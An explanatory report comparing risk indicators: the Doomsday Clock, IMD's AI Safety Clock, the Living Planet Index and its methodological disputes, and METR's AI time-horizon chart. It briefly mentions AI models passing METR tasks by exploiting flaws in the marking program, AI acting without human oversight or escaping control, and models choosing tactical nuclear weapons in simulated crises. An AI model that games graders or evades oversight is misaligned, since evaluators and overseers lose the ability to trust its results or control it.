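This answers the complaint that the Clock is a bad prediction, but it doesn't quite explain how the Bulletin uses the Clock. In 2020 the board announced that the security situation was more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War. Interviewed for Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the Bulletin's representative said that it had thought 2018 was as dangerous as 1953, when the Clock had the same setting. These are factual comparisons that could be wrong, even though they don't include probabilities. The comparison with a doctor also has a weakness, because doctors can test their judgement by finding out what happened to their many patients. The board has only one world to assess, and there might be no survivors to study the outcome that would best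 test its judgement.

Other critics accuse the board of setting the clock according to its politics. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) describes the latest announcement as a performance that serves progressive causes. Benedict had replied to similar charges that the hand moved as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones, and that its farthest setting from midnight came under George H. W. Bush. She also wrote that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as towards it. This overstated the balance, since by 2015 it had moved away eight times and towards midnight 13 times.

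The board recommends policies. Its 2026 statement, for example, urges Congress to reject Trump's "war on renewable energy". Readers may therefore suspect that the board, like WWF, prefers an alarming figure. They can check most of the facts in the statement, such as the expiry of a treaty, but not whether those facts justify moving the clock four seconds.

### Attention and fear

People notice the Clock. The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* calls it a "fun annual news event" and shows a page of headlines from 2018. The Bulletin's history lists works that refer to it, including songs by The Clash and The Who, the comic *Watchmen* and an episode of the TV drama *Madam Secretary*. In that episode, the US secretary of state tries to talk the Bulletin out of moving the hand because it would hurt the president's chances of re-election.

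There is little evidence that the Clock changes what governments do. Benedict argues that the world has avoided catastrophe because leaders have so far heeded warnings, but she doesn't show that they heeded the Clock's. In 2026 the board complained that the major powers had ignored its 2025 warning.

Any effect of the Clock would also be hard to isolate, because the whole world sees the same setting at the same time and the hand moves in response to events that would have alarmed people anyway. Kelley and Simmons could compare countries with different trafficking grades, but the Clock has no comparison group. Unlike the trafficking reports, the board does not grade governments separately, although its statement criticises some by name.

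Research on frightening messages in general gives a rough idea of what to expect. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, with about 27,000 participants, that tested messages designed to cause fear. On average the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when the recommended action had to be done only once. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

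These findings count against the common claim that fear paralyses people. But much of this research concerns personal health, where a frightened person can get a vaccination or a check-up. Someone frightened by the Clock can only act less directly, for example by writing to a politician. The Bulletin's full statement lists things governments could do, such as resuming talks on nuclear weapons, but headlines about 85 seconds usually leave them out. Studies of single messages also don't show what happens when people hear every January that things have never been worse. They might become more worried or get used to it, as people seem to get used to unusual weather.

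### IMD's AI Safety Clock

In September 2024 IMD, a Swiss business school, started the AI Safety Clock, which covers only AI. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could become dangerous for humanity. IMD uses this phrase for highly capable AI systems that act without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* explains that the school copied the format because the Doomsday Clock had succeeded in raising awareness of nuclear risk.

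IMD names three factors:

- sophistication, or how well AI reasons and solves problems;
- autonomy, or how far it works without human input;
- execution, or how much it can affect the world through robots, infrastructure, social networks and weapons.

Staff also consider laws and companies' safety policies, which could slow or reverse the clock. They follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through a private dashboard, and add their own research and outside experts' opinions.

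The AI Safety Clock first moved in December 2024, going forward three minutes after advances in AI agents and open-source models and closer ties between AI companies and the defence industry (IMD, 2024). In September 2025 it moved forward another four minutes, to 20 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2025). The latest reading, announced in March 2026, is 18 minutes. IMD (2026) attributes the change to more capable models, the spread of AI agents through ordinary business software, and the growing use of AI in infrastructure and weapons.

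#### What the method adds

IMD's clock has a narrower subject than the Bulletin's, so readers don't have to work out whether a drought or a missile test moved it. Its three factors also give some idea of how the danger would arise, since a clever system with no autonomy and no access to machinery could do less harm than one with all three. In March 2026 IMD described developments that might cause the next move, including agents that run continuously across several organisations with little supervision, and models that plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. Outsiders can watch for these developments, so they get more warning than the Bulletin usually gives.

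The monitoring adds less than readers might expect from its scale. IMD doesn't publish scores for the three factors, their weights or a rule for turning them into minutes, so one person could reasonably set the clock at 10 minutes to midnight and another at 40 using the same 3,470 news feeds. Feeds also carry more stories when an industry attracts more attention, so a busy period for AI companies could look like a dangerous one. IMD is right that combining independent judgements can make them more accurate, but it doesn't publish the individual judgements, so readers can't see how far its experts disagree. It also admits that there are few, if any, true experts on this risk.

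IMD describes its AI Safety Clock's reading in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Michael Wade, the professor who leads the project, wrote in TIME a month after the launch that the 29-minute reading was "based on hard data" and measured how close the world was to a critical tipping point. He said the world was about halfway there. The clock's website calls the setting symbolic and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. If the website is right, "halfway" has no clear meaning, because nobody knows the total distance to the tipping point.

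#### The same objections

The AI Safety Clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, a rate that would bring it to midnight in about September 2028. IMD makes no such forecast, and the calculation is meaningful only if every minute represents the same increase in risk. But readers who see the clock move steadily towards midnight have good reason to try it. If the pace continues, IMD will soon have to declare that the tipping point has arrived or, as the Bulletin did, start making smaller moves.

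The AI Safety Clock also combines unlike things, even though it covers only AI. The March 2026 announcement discusses job cuts at the payments company Block, a partnership to build mobile networks, sales of humanoid robots and a study in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The study plainly bears on the danger of giving AI control over weapons. The job cuts have a less clear connection to uncontrolled AI, and IMD doesn't say whether they affected the reading. They may be more relevant to gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any system escaping control.

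The factors can also move in opposite directions, and the published reading shows only the net result. During those six months, the European Union began enforcing its AI law, which should have moved the clock back if regulation matters, while the United States removed restrictions. AI capabilities rarely decline, so almost any move away from midnight would have to come from better regulation and safeguards. A clock with separate hands for capability and safeguards would show whether the gap between them was growing.

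The times on the two clocks can't be meaningfully compared, because their midnights are different events and neither clock has a scale. The Bulletin's midnight is a catastrophe, which people would notice, while IMD's is the point at which AI could become dangerous to humanity, which might pass without anyone agreeing that it had. Some readers will compare the clocks anyway, since IMD borrowed the design to make its own easier to recognise. At 18 minutes, the AI clock is almost 13 times as far from midnight as the Doomsday Clock, which readers could take to mean that AI is a minor part of the total danger.

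## The Living Planet Index, an average of many trends

Anyone can recalculate the Living Planet Index, because its compilers publish the formula, the weights and most of the data. Several teams of scientists have tried, and some got much smaller declines than the official 73%. Nobody can recalculate the Doomsday Clock or the AI Safety Clock in this way.

WWF started the index in 1997, and scientists at the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) calculate it. ZSL's *Living Planet Index* compares it to a stock market index, which follows the value of a set of shares. The 2026 edition covers 5,790 species of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians from 1970 to 2022. It leaves out plants and invertebrates, such as insects.

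### From counts to an index

The index's basic unit is a population, meaning animals of one species monitored in one place over a period of years. The records come from more than 4,200 sources, including journal articles and government reports (Deinet, Marconi and colleagues, 2024, *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*). Some are head counts, and others give density or a stand-in such as the number of nests. ZSL can combine them because the calculation uses only proportional changes.

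ZSL first removes duplicate records, non-native species and any single population that would noticeably shift a trend on its own. McRae, Marconi and colleagues, in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, set out the remaining steps:

1. If a record contains a zero, add 1% of the record's average to every value in it. Later steps divide one year's number by another's, which doesn't work with zeros.
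2. Fill in the missing years. If a record has six or more counts, fit a smooth curve through them. If it has fewer, or the curve fits badly, assume a constant rate of change from each count to the next.
3. For each pair of consecutive years, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. If a population goes from N₁ to N₂, the change is d = log₁₀(N₂ ÷ N₁). Limit d to between −1 and 1, so that no population can grow or shrink more than tenfold in a year.
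4. Average d over all the populations of a species, so that a species with fifty monitored populations counts no more than a species with one.
5. Average the species within each of 57 subsets, such as the land birds of sub-Saharan Africa. Combine the subsets using weights based on how many known species each contains. Land, fresh water and the sea each count for a third of the total.
6. Set the index to 1 in 1970 and update it each year:

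index this year = index last year × 10^D,

where D is the weighted average of d for that year. ZSL then evens out the line with a three-year running average. In the 2024 edition the index ended at about 0.27, which is a 73% decline over 50 years, or about 2.6% a year.

The index depends heavily on its weights. Scientists have studied birds in Europe and North America far more than frogs in the Amazon, so an unweighted average mostly describes well-studied animals in well-studied places. In the public data from early 2022, reptiles and amphibians made up 7% of the land populations, but ZSL gives them between 32% and 48% of the weight on land, depending on the region. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports a decline from 1970 to 2012 of 58% with the weights and 20% without them. Weighting by the number of species is defensible, but it makes a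 few hundred poorly studied populations very influential. The makers of an AI index would also have to defend their weights.

### Two kinds of average

ZSL averages logarithms and converts the result back, which gives a geometric mean. For two numbers, this is the square root of their product, whereas the more familiar arithmetic mean is their sum divided by two.

Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 10 and another rises from 100 to 190. The total is 200 before and after. The first population is now 0.1 times its old size and the second is 1.9 times, so the two averages are

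arithmetic: (0.1 + 1.9) ÷ 2 = 1.00, or no change;

geometric: √(0.1 × 1.9) ≈ 0.44, or a 56% decline.

The geometric mean would stay the same only if the second population grew tenfold, to 1,000. There would then be 1,010 animals instead of 200.

A simple total has worse problems than the geometric mean. ZSL reports that wild tigers increased from about 3,200 in 2010 to 5,700 in 2025. In a total that also included a few large fish stocks, neither that recovery nor the loss of every tiger would be visible. The geometric mean gives a 50% fall in tigers the same weight as a 50% fall in herring. It also suits the way animals breed, since a population that halves has to double to recover, and the two changes cancel out in the mean. It reacts strongly when a population nearly disappears, which is useful to conservationists who want a warning before a species dies out. But most readers will take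 "an average decline of 73%" to mean that 73% of the animals have gone.

### The results

The 2024 edition used 34,836 populations of 5,495 species. Deinet and colleagues give these results for 1970 to 2020.

| Part of the index | Average decline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| World | 73% | 67–78% |
| Fresh water | 85% | 77–90% |
| Land | 69% | 55–79% |
| Sea | 56% | 43–66% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 95% | 90–97% |
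| Africa | 76% | 49–89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 60% | 36–76% |
| North America | 39% | 14–57% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 35% | 10–53% |

The 2026 edition gives the same figures for the world, fresh water and Latin America, and 80% for Africa. Africa's figure may have changed because the index included more African species than before, 38% more according to Ritchie. Europe's decline is relatively small partly because people there had destroyed so much wildlife before 1970.

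To get the confidence intervals, ZSL recalculates the index 10,000 times with random samples of the species. The intervals show how much the result depends on which species are in the database. They don't cover the choice of weights, the 1% that ZSL adds to records with zeros, or any other decision about method.

According to Ritchie, 43% of the populations are increasing, 7% are stable, and the other half are declining. Deinet and colleagues explain that the increases don't cancel out the declines because the steepest declines are larger than the steepest increases, and many of those declines are in heavily weighted groups, such as the reptiles and amphibians of Latin America.

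In 2024 ZSL began drawing the index on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis the line flattened as the values became small, and readers might have thought the decline was ending. But the experiments with COVID-19 charts suggest that many people will misread amounts on the new axis.

### What the headlines got wrong

Journalists often mistake the headline figure for the share of wildlife that has been lost or is declining. Genetic Literacy Project's *68% decline in animal populations?* (2023) quotes coverage of earlier editions, including *The Guardian*'s "Humanity has wiped out 60% of animal populations since 1970" and the World Economic Forum's "We've lost 60% of wildlife in less than 50 years". The first describes whole populations disappearing, and the second a fall in the total number of animals. KarmActive's *73% Wildlife Decline Since 1970* (April 2026) stated that three in four monitored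 populations had shrunk, when the true share was about half.

Even WWF was imprecise when its press release (WWF, 2024) announced a 73% decline in "the average size of monitored wildlife populations". ZSL averages the proportional change in each population. In the example with two populations, the average size is 100 animals before and after, yet the geometric mean falls by 56%. The press release for the next edition, 3BL Media's *Amid an average 73% decline in wildlife population sizes*, is more accurate because "average" describes the decline.

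News coverage of the 2026 edition was mixed in how clearly it presented the figure as an average. Price (2026), *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend*, kept "on average" in its summary. Barrett (2026), *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970*, mentioned averages and monitoring in its summary but not in its headline.

### A few extreme declines

In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues, including a ZSL scientist, tested how much the overall decline depended on the populations that had declined most. Removing less than 3% of the populations turned the decline into an increase, according to *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024).

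A geometric mean makes this possible. If 97 of 100 populations stay the same and three shrink to a thousandth of their size, the geometric mean falls by 19%, while the arithmetic mean falls by only 3%.

Removing only the worst declines would raise any average, so Leung and colleagues also used a statistical model to identify clusters of extreme trends in both directions. These clusters contained about 1.4% of populations, a figure that *Global monitoring for biodiversity* repeats. The other 98.6% had no overall trend, although some groups of animals in the Indo-Pacific were clearly declining.

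ZSL runs a simpler two-sided test for each edition. When Deinet and colleagues removed the most extreme 2.5% or 5% of both increases and declines, the index changed little. Removing 10% reduced the decline from 73% to 61%. The two teams chose their outliers differently and used different editions of the data, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Collapsing populations are real, and a wildlife index should include them. But the 73% figure doesn't show whether most populations are shrinking or a small number are collapsing. The difference matters for conservation, because if only a few are collapsing, the best use of money is to find and protect them.

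### Random ups and downs

Falko Buschke and colleagues raised a different objection in 2021. They simulated populations that were equally likely to gain or lose a given number of animals. The average size stayed the same, but the index fell. A population of 50 that gains ten animals grows to 1.2 times its size, and one that loses ten shrinks to 0.8 times. The geometric mean of 1.2 and 0.8 is about 0.98, so the index falls by about 2% even though the gain and the loss are equal. Buschke and colleagues estimated that random fluctuation had exaggerated the decline in the real index by 9.6%, but they still found a substantial decline.

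Toszogyova and colleagues defend the index on this point, though they criticise it on others. In Buschke's simulation, the populations drift further apart in size. Many become rare, and any that reach zero stay there. All of them would eventually die out, so a falling index is a fair description. In Toszogyova and colleagues' own simulations of 500 populations, the index stayed level both when populations fluctuated around a fixed size and when they were as likely to double as to halve.

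### Short records, old vipers and zeros

ZSL reported a fall of about 70%, but other scientists who analysed the same kind of data had found that increases and declines were roughly in balance. Toszogyova and colleagues went through ZSL's computer code to find out why the results differed, and concluded that several steps push the index down.

One is the use of very short records. Suppose a population always has three animals, but surveyors miscount. One pair of surveys finds three and then five, and another finds three and then one. The errors are the same size, but the geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, so a stable population seems to have shrunk by a quarter. ZSL reduces such errors in longer records by fitting a smooth curve, but it doesn't do this for records with fewer than six counts. Leaving out the records with only two counts made the decline 14.3% smaller.

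Scarce data from the 1970s also weaken the index. Each year's index builds on the year before, so an early fall affects every later value. In the data that Toszogyova and colleagues used, a single declining population of vipers represented all the land reptiles and amphibians of Europe and northern Asia from 1974 to 1977. Removing those four counts changed the final index for the region's land animals from 0.826, a decline of 17%, to 1.721, an increase of 72%.

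The treatment of zeros has the largest effect. Suppose a survey finds ten frogs one year and none the next. The average count is five, so ZSL adds 1% of that, or 0.05, to both counts, and the population seems to shrink from 10.05 to 0.05, or about 200-fold. The cap then reduces this to a tenfold fall. The size of the fall therefore depends almost entirely on ZSL's choice of 1% and its cap. If the frogs are back the following year, the rise cancels the fall, but a fall to zero at the end of a record stays in the index, whether the frogs have died out or the surveyors came in the wrong week.

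### The reply and the rejoinder

The ZSL team replied that its critics had not followed all the published steps. They had kept duplicate records, switched off the tenfold cap without explaining why, and split records at any zero in the middle, which created more short records for them to remove. To see how much each choice mattered, McRae and colleagues recalculated the index from 1970 to 2016 using almost the same data, with ZSL's weights throughout.

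| Method | Decline, 1970–2016 |
|---|---|
| ZSL's own | 62% |
| Zeros as missing data, records cut at zeros | 36% |
| The same, without records of fewer than five counts | 16% |
| The same again, with the cap switched back on | 27% |
| Zeros as missing data, no cutting, no short records, no duplicates, cap on | 29% |

The last row follows ZSL's procedure except in how it handles zeros and short records, and its decline is still less than half the official one. Those two choices therefore explain most of the gap, and the critics' departures from the published steps explain the rest.

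McRae and colleagues object most to which data the critics excluded. The critics' filters removed 79% of the land populations from Latin America's tropics and nearby regions, compared with 21% from most of North America. This left 172 populations to represent the thousands of species in the tropical region, which has the most weight in the land part of the index. The filters would also exclude a study of 42 African birds of prey over 20 to 40 years, because it had only two counts for each population. If poor countries have both the worst declines and the shortest records, leaving out short records hides those declines.

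The team also responded to doubts about the early years. ZSL had excluded the vipers since 2020. When the team started the index in 1980, 1990 or 2000 instead of 1970, the average decline stayed between 2.5% and 2.8% a year, so the sparse data from the 1970s can't account for the whole trend.

In *Reply to: Maximising time-series inclusion*, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova answered an earlier draft of ZSL's reply. They accept that ZSL can justify each of its decisions, but point out that including short records, weighting by number of species and counting zeros as steep falls all push the index down. They think wide coverage isn't worth having if the extra data are biased. They reject ZSL's treatment of zeros entirely. Multiplication can't handle a zero, so they consider any number ZSL puts in its place invented, and they think scientists should study extinctions separately. For the remaining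 data, they would look at how the trends of whole records are distributed, as *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends* did, instead of multiplying yearly averages. They concede that they can't tell whether the true decline is milder than the official one.

A later simulation supports the critics on zeros. In *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues, working with three ZSL scientists, simulated stable populations and then deleted data at random. The index kept the right general shape until 95% of the data were gone. But when they put zeros into the stable populations in the same places as in the real database, the index fell. The database had few zeros before 1980, but the number grew to a peak of 3,401 in 2013, so more monitoring can make the trend look worse.

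The test by Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues shows how zeros can affect the index, but it doesn't show that the real zeros are mistakes. The zeros they added to stable populations were errors by design, whereas some of the real ones record local extinctions. Their test also left out the index's weights. When they treated the zeros in the real data as missing, the index still fell.

ZSL has not adopted the critics' changes. McRae and colleagues write that they will keep the original rules while they test alternatives, such as treating a run of zeros at the end of a record differently from one in the middle. Canada's version of the index already counts zeros as missing, because its compilers could inspect every record and judged that most zeros were failed observations. The choice made almost no difference to the Canadian index. *Navigating methodological decisions*, a study of that index, finds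 no consensus on the best method.

### How much of the 73% is secure

The direction of the global trend is fairly certain. All 14 weighted versions that McRae and colleagues calculated show a decline, and Buschke's team found one after allowing for random fluctuation. WWF points to other measures that are also getting worse, including the Red List Index, which tracks species' risk of extinction. Those measures can't confirm any particular percentage decline because they measure different things.

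The direction of the trend is less certain for some parts of the index. For land animals, the critics' strictest version shows an increase instead of a decline, but it discards most of the tropical American data. Some unweighted versions also rise. The claim that wildlife is declining on average therefore depends partly on the view that the average should represent all known species, including the many that scientists have barely studied. That seems the right aim for an index of the living planet, but the data for it are sparse.

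The size of the decline is uncertain. The same records can yield a decline of anywhere from 16% to 62% by 2016, a far wider range than the official confidence interval. The true figure could lie outside even that range, and there is no complete count of the world's vertebrates to check the index against. Many monitored populations live in protected areas, where animals may do better than elsewhere, so the index could also understate the decline.

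Most people who saw the headline have probably not heard any of this. ZSL's table of common misreadings is in a technical supplement, and the dispute over method has taken place in journals and preprints. There is no good measure of how many readers see a correction, but journalists have made much the same mistakes since at least 2018, despite repeated explanations. Corrections about method are even harder to pass on because there is no new number to replace the old one. WWF could help by putting the share of declining populations next to the 73% in its headlines, since most people can understand "half are declining" without an explanation.

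### Use in treaties

WWF created the index to communicate with the public, and governments took it up later. In 2002 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, set a target of slowing the loss of nature by 2010. They adopted the index as one of several ways to measure progress, and used it again to track their 2020 targets, which they failed to meet.

The Living Planet Index has a smaller role in the current agreement, the Kunming-Montreal framework of 2022. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025) explains that the framework recommends "headline" indicators to every country and makes others optional. The Living Planet Index is optional, while the Red List Index is a headline indicator. One of the framework's goals is to increase the abundance of native species, but no headline indicator measures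 how many animals there are.

McRae, Cornford and colleagues found 483 English-language policy documents since 2015 that mention the Living Planet Index, excluding WWF's own, compared with 754 for the Red List Index. These citations don't show that any government acted differently. Because the index is a global average, it doesn't rate individual governments as the trafficking tiers do.

Versions for single countries would come closer to doing so. Canada has included one in its official environmental statistics since 2014, and Australia's Treasury uses a similar index of threatened species. Few other countries have done the same, and many lack the regular wildlife monitoring needed to calculate one.

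## How METR's time-horizon chart is made and what it measures

METR publishes the data and code behind its time-horizon chart, so critics can recalculate it, as they did with the Living Planet Index. Each point on the chart represents an AI model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its 50% time horizon on the vertical axis, which is usually logarithmic. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

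### Timing people and testing models

For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives looking up a fact on Google as an example of a task of about four minutes. A review of METR's work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mentions the eight-hour example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip. Every task comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

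METR measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it and timing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the chart, describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took three people one, two and four hours would count as a two-hour task.

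For 29% of the tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate of how long a human would take, because too few people succeeded or their times were otherwise unusable, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Estimates are far more common among the long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 announcement of this suite, reports human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

METR then gives the AI model software tools for running commands and reading the results, and has it attempt each task six to eight times. Staff look for runs in which the model passed by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the marking program, and correct those scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks for each model.

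### From passes and failures to hours

For each AI model, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t).

Here t is the task's length in minutes. If p is the chance of success, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), so even odds give a value of zero. The number α is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles. METR chooses the α and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

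Setting the log-odds to zero gives log₂(t) = α ÷ β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α ÷ β) minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Therefore

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39 ÷ β).

If a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, because 1.39 ÷ 0.6 is about 2.31 and 120 × 2^(−2.31) is about 24. The same curve gives the model's chance of success on tasks of any other length.

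| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, which has two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original research, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that a model can improve on hard tasks and have a lower 80% horizon as a result. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the success rates it predicts for short ones.

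Time horizons at higher reliability are even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than METR has in its whole suite.

### Hours of human work

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can do, expressed as how long those tasks take people. Many people mistake it for how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. A long run also doesn't prove that a model has a long horizon. METR would count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work without talking to each other.

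The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task is often much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. After a model fails at a task, trying again is therefore less likely to work than "50%" suggests.

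The people in the comparison are also new to the work, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the project might need much less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of that employee's work. A 50% success rate is too low for some work. Kwa thinks that certain tasks, where mistakes are costly or hard to spot, need a success rate of 98% or more.

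### The record since March 2025

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, Ben West and colleagues. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, which are more like ordinary work.

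If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ d) in a year. This factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so small changes in the estimate make a large difference to forecasts based on the chart.

The first large revision, Time Horizon 1.1, came in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then remeasured 14 models. The table shows five of them, with horizons in minutes.

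| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | New 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The older models' horizons went down and the newer ones' went up, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster growth to companies' rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding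 successful attempts, and argued that they couldn't keep increasing it as quickly once it made up a large share of their computing budgets.

Models soon became too capable for the suite to measure reliably. In February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March this prediction already seemed much too cautious, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

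METR published a new version with longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and the predicted slowdown has not arrived.

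Models did worse on the update's tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

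Training methods may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. The chart's original tasks all had such answers, so they came from the area where reinforcement learning has helped most. METR can't use a program to mark the judgement tasks, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

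### Level and slope

Most criticism of the chart applies either to its level, meaning how many hours a particular model gets, or to its slope, meaning how fast the horizon doubles. If the trend is steady, it has the form

log₂(horizon) = a + m ÷ d,

where m is the number of months since some starting date and d is the doubling time. The number a sets the level. Suppose that all the human times are twice as long as they should be. All the horizons are then also twice as long as they should be, which adds 1 to a and leaves d unchanged. On a logarithmic chart the whole line moves up without tilting. An error can change the slope only if it affects short tasks differently from long ones, or old models differently from new ones.

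Kwa considers the slope the more important result. He writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. That gap would matter to someone deciding whether to give the model a five-hour job, but at the current pace it is only about three months of progress.

### Why a single horizon is uncertain

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises the chart for using unrealistic tasks and too few human testers. METR's own *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, supports the second criticism, at least for individual tasks. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task listed at eight hours could easily take a typical professional three hours.

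Random errors like these probably make the best models' horizons too high. Some of the tasks at the top of the list are there because someone happened to be slow or an expert guessed too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the task times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, though Barry considers the result very uncertain.

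METR leaves out failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up on a task after five hours has provided some evidence that it takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Horizons also depend on who attempts the tasks, since top engineers at AI companies would have been faster, which would have made every horizon shorter.

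#### Saturation

The level is least certain for the best models because of saturation, which occurs when a test is so easy that it can't distinguish the best systems. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 the suite had few such tasks left, and none longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the curve depended more on the curve's assumed shape than on evidence.

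The way the curve is fitted can lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve was flatter, which extended the 50% horizon to lengths where there were few tasks to constrain it. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

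Other reasonable choices also change the result for this model.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Correcting for random error in task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both of these changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

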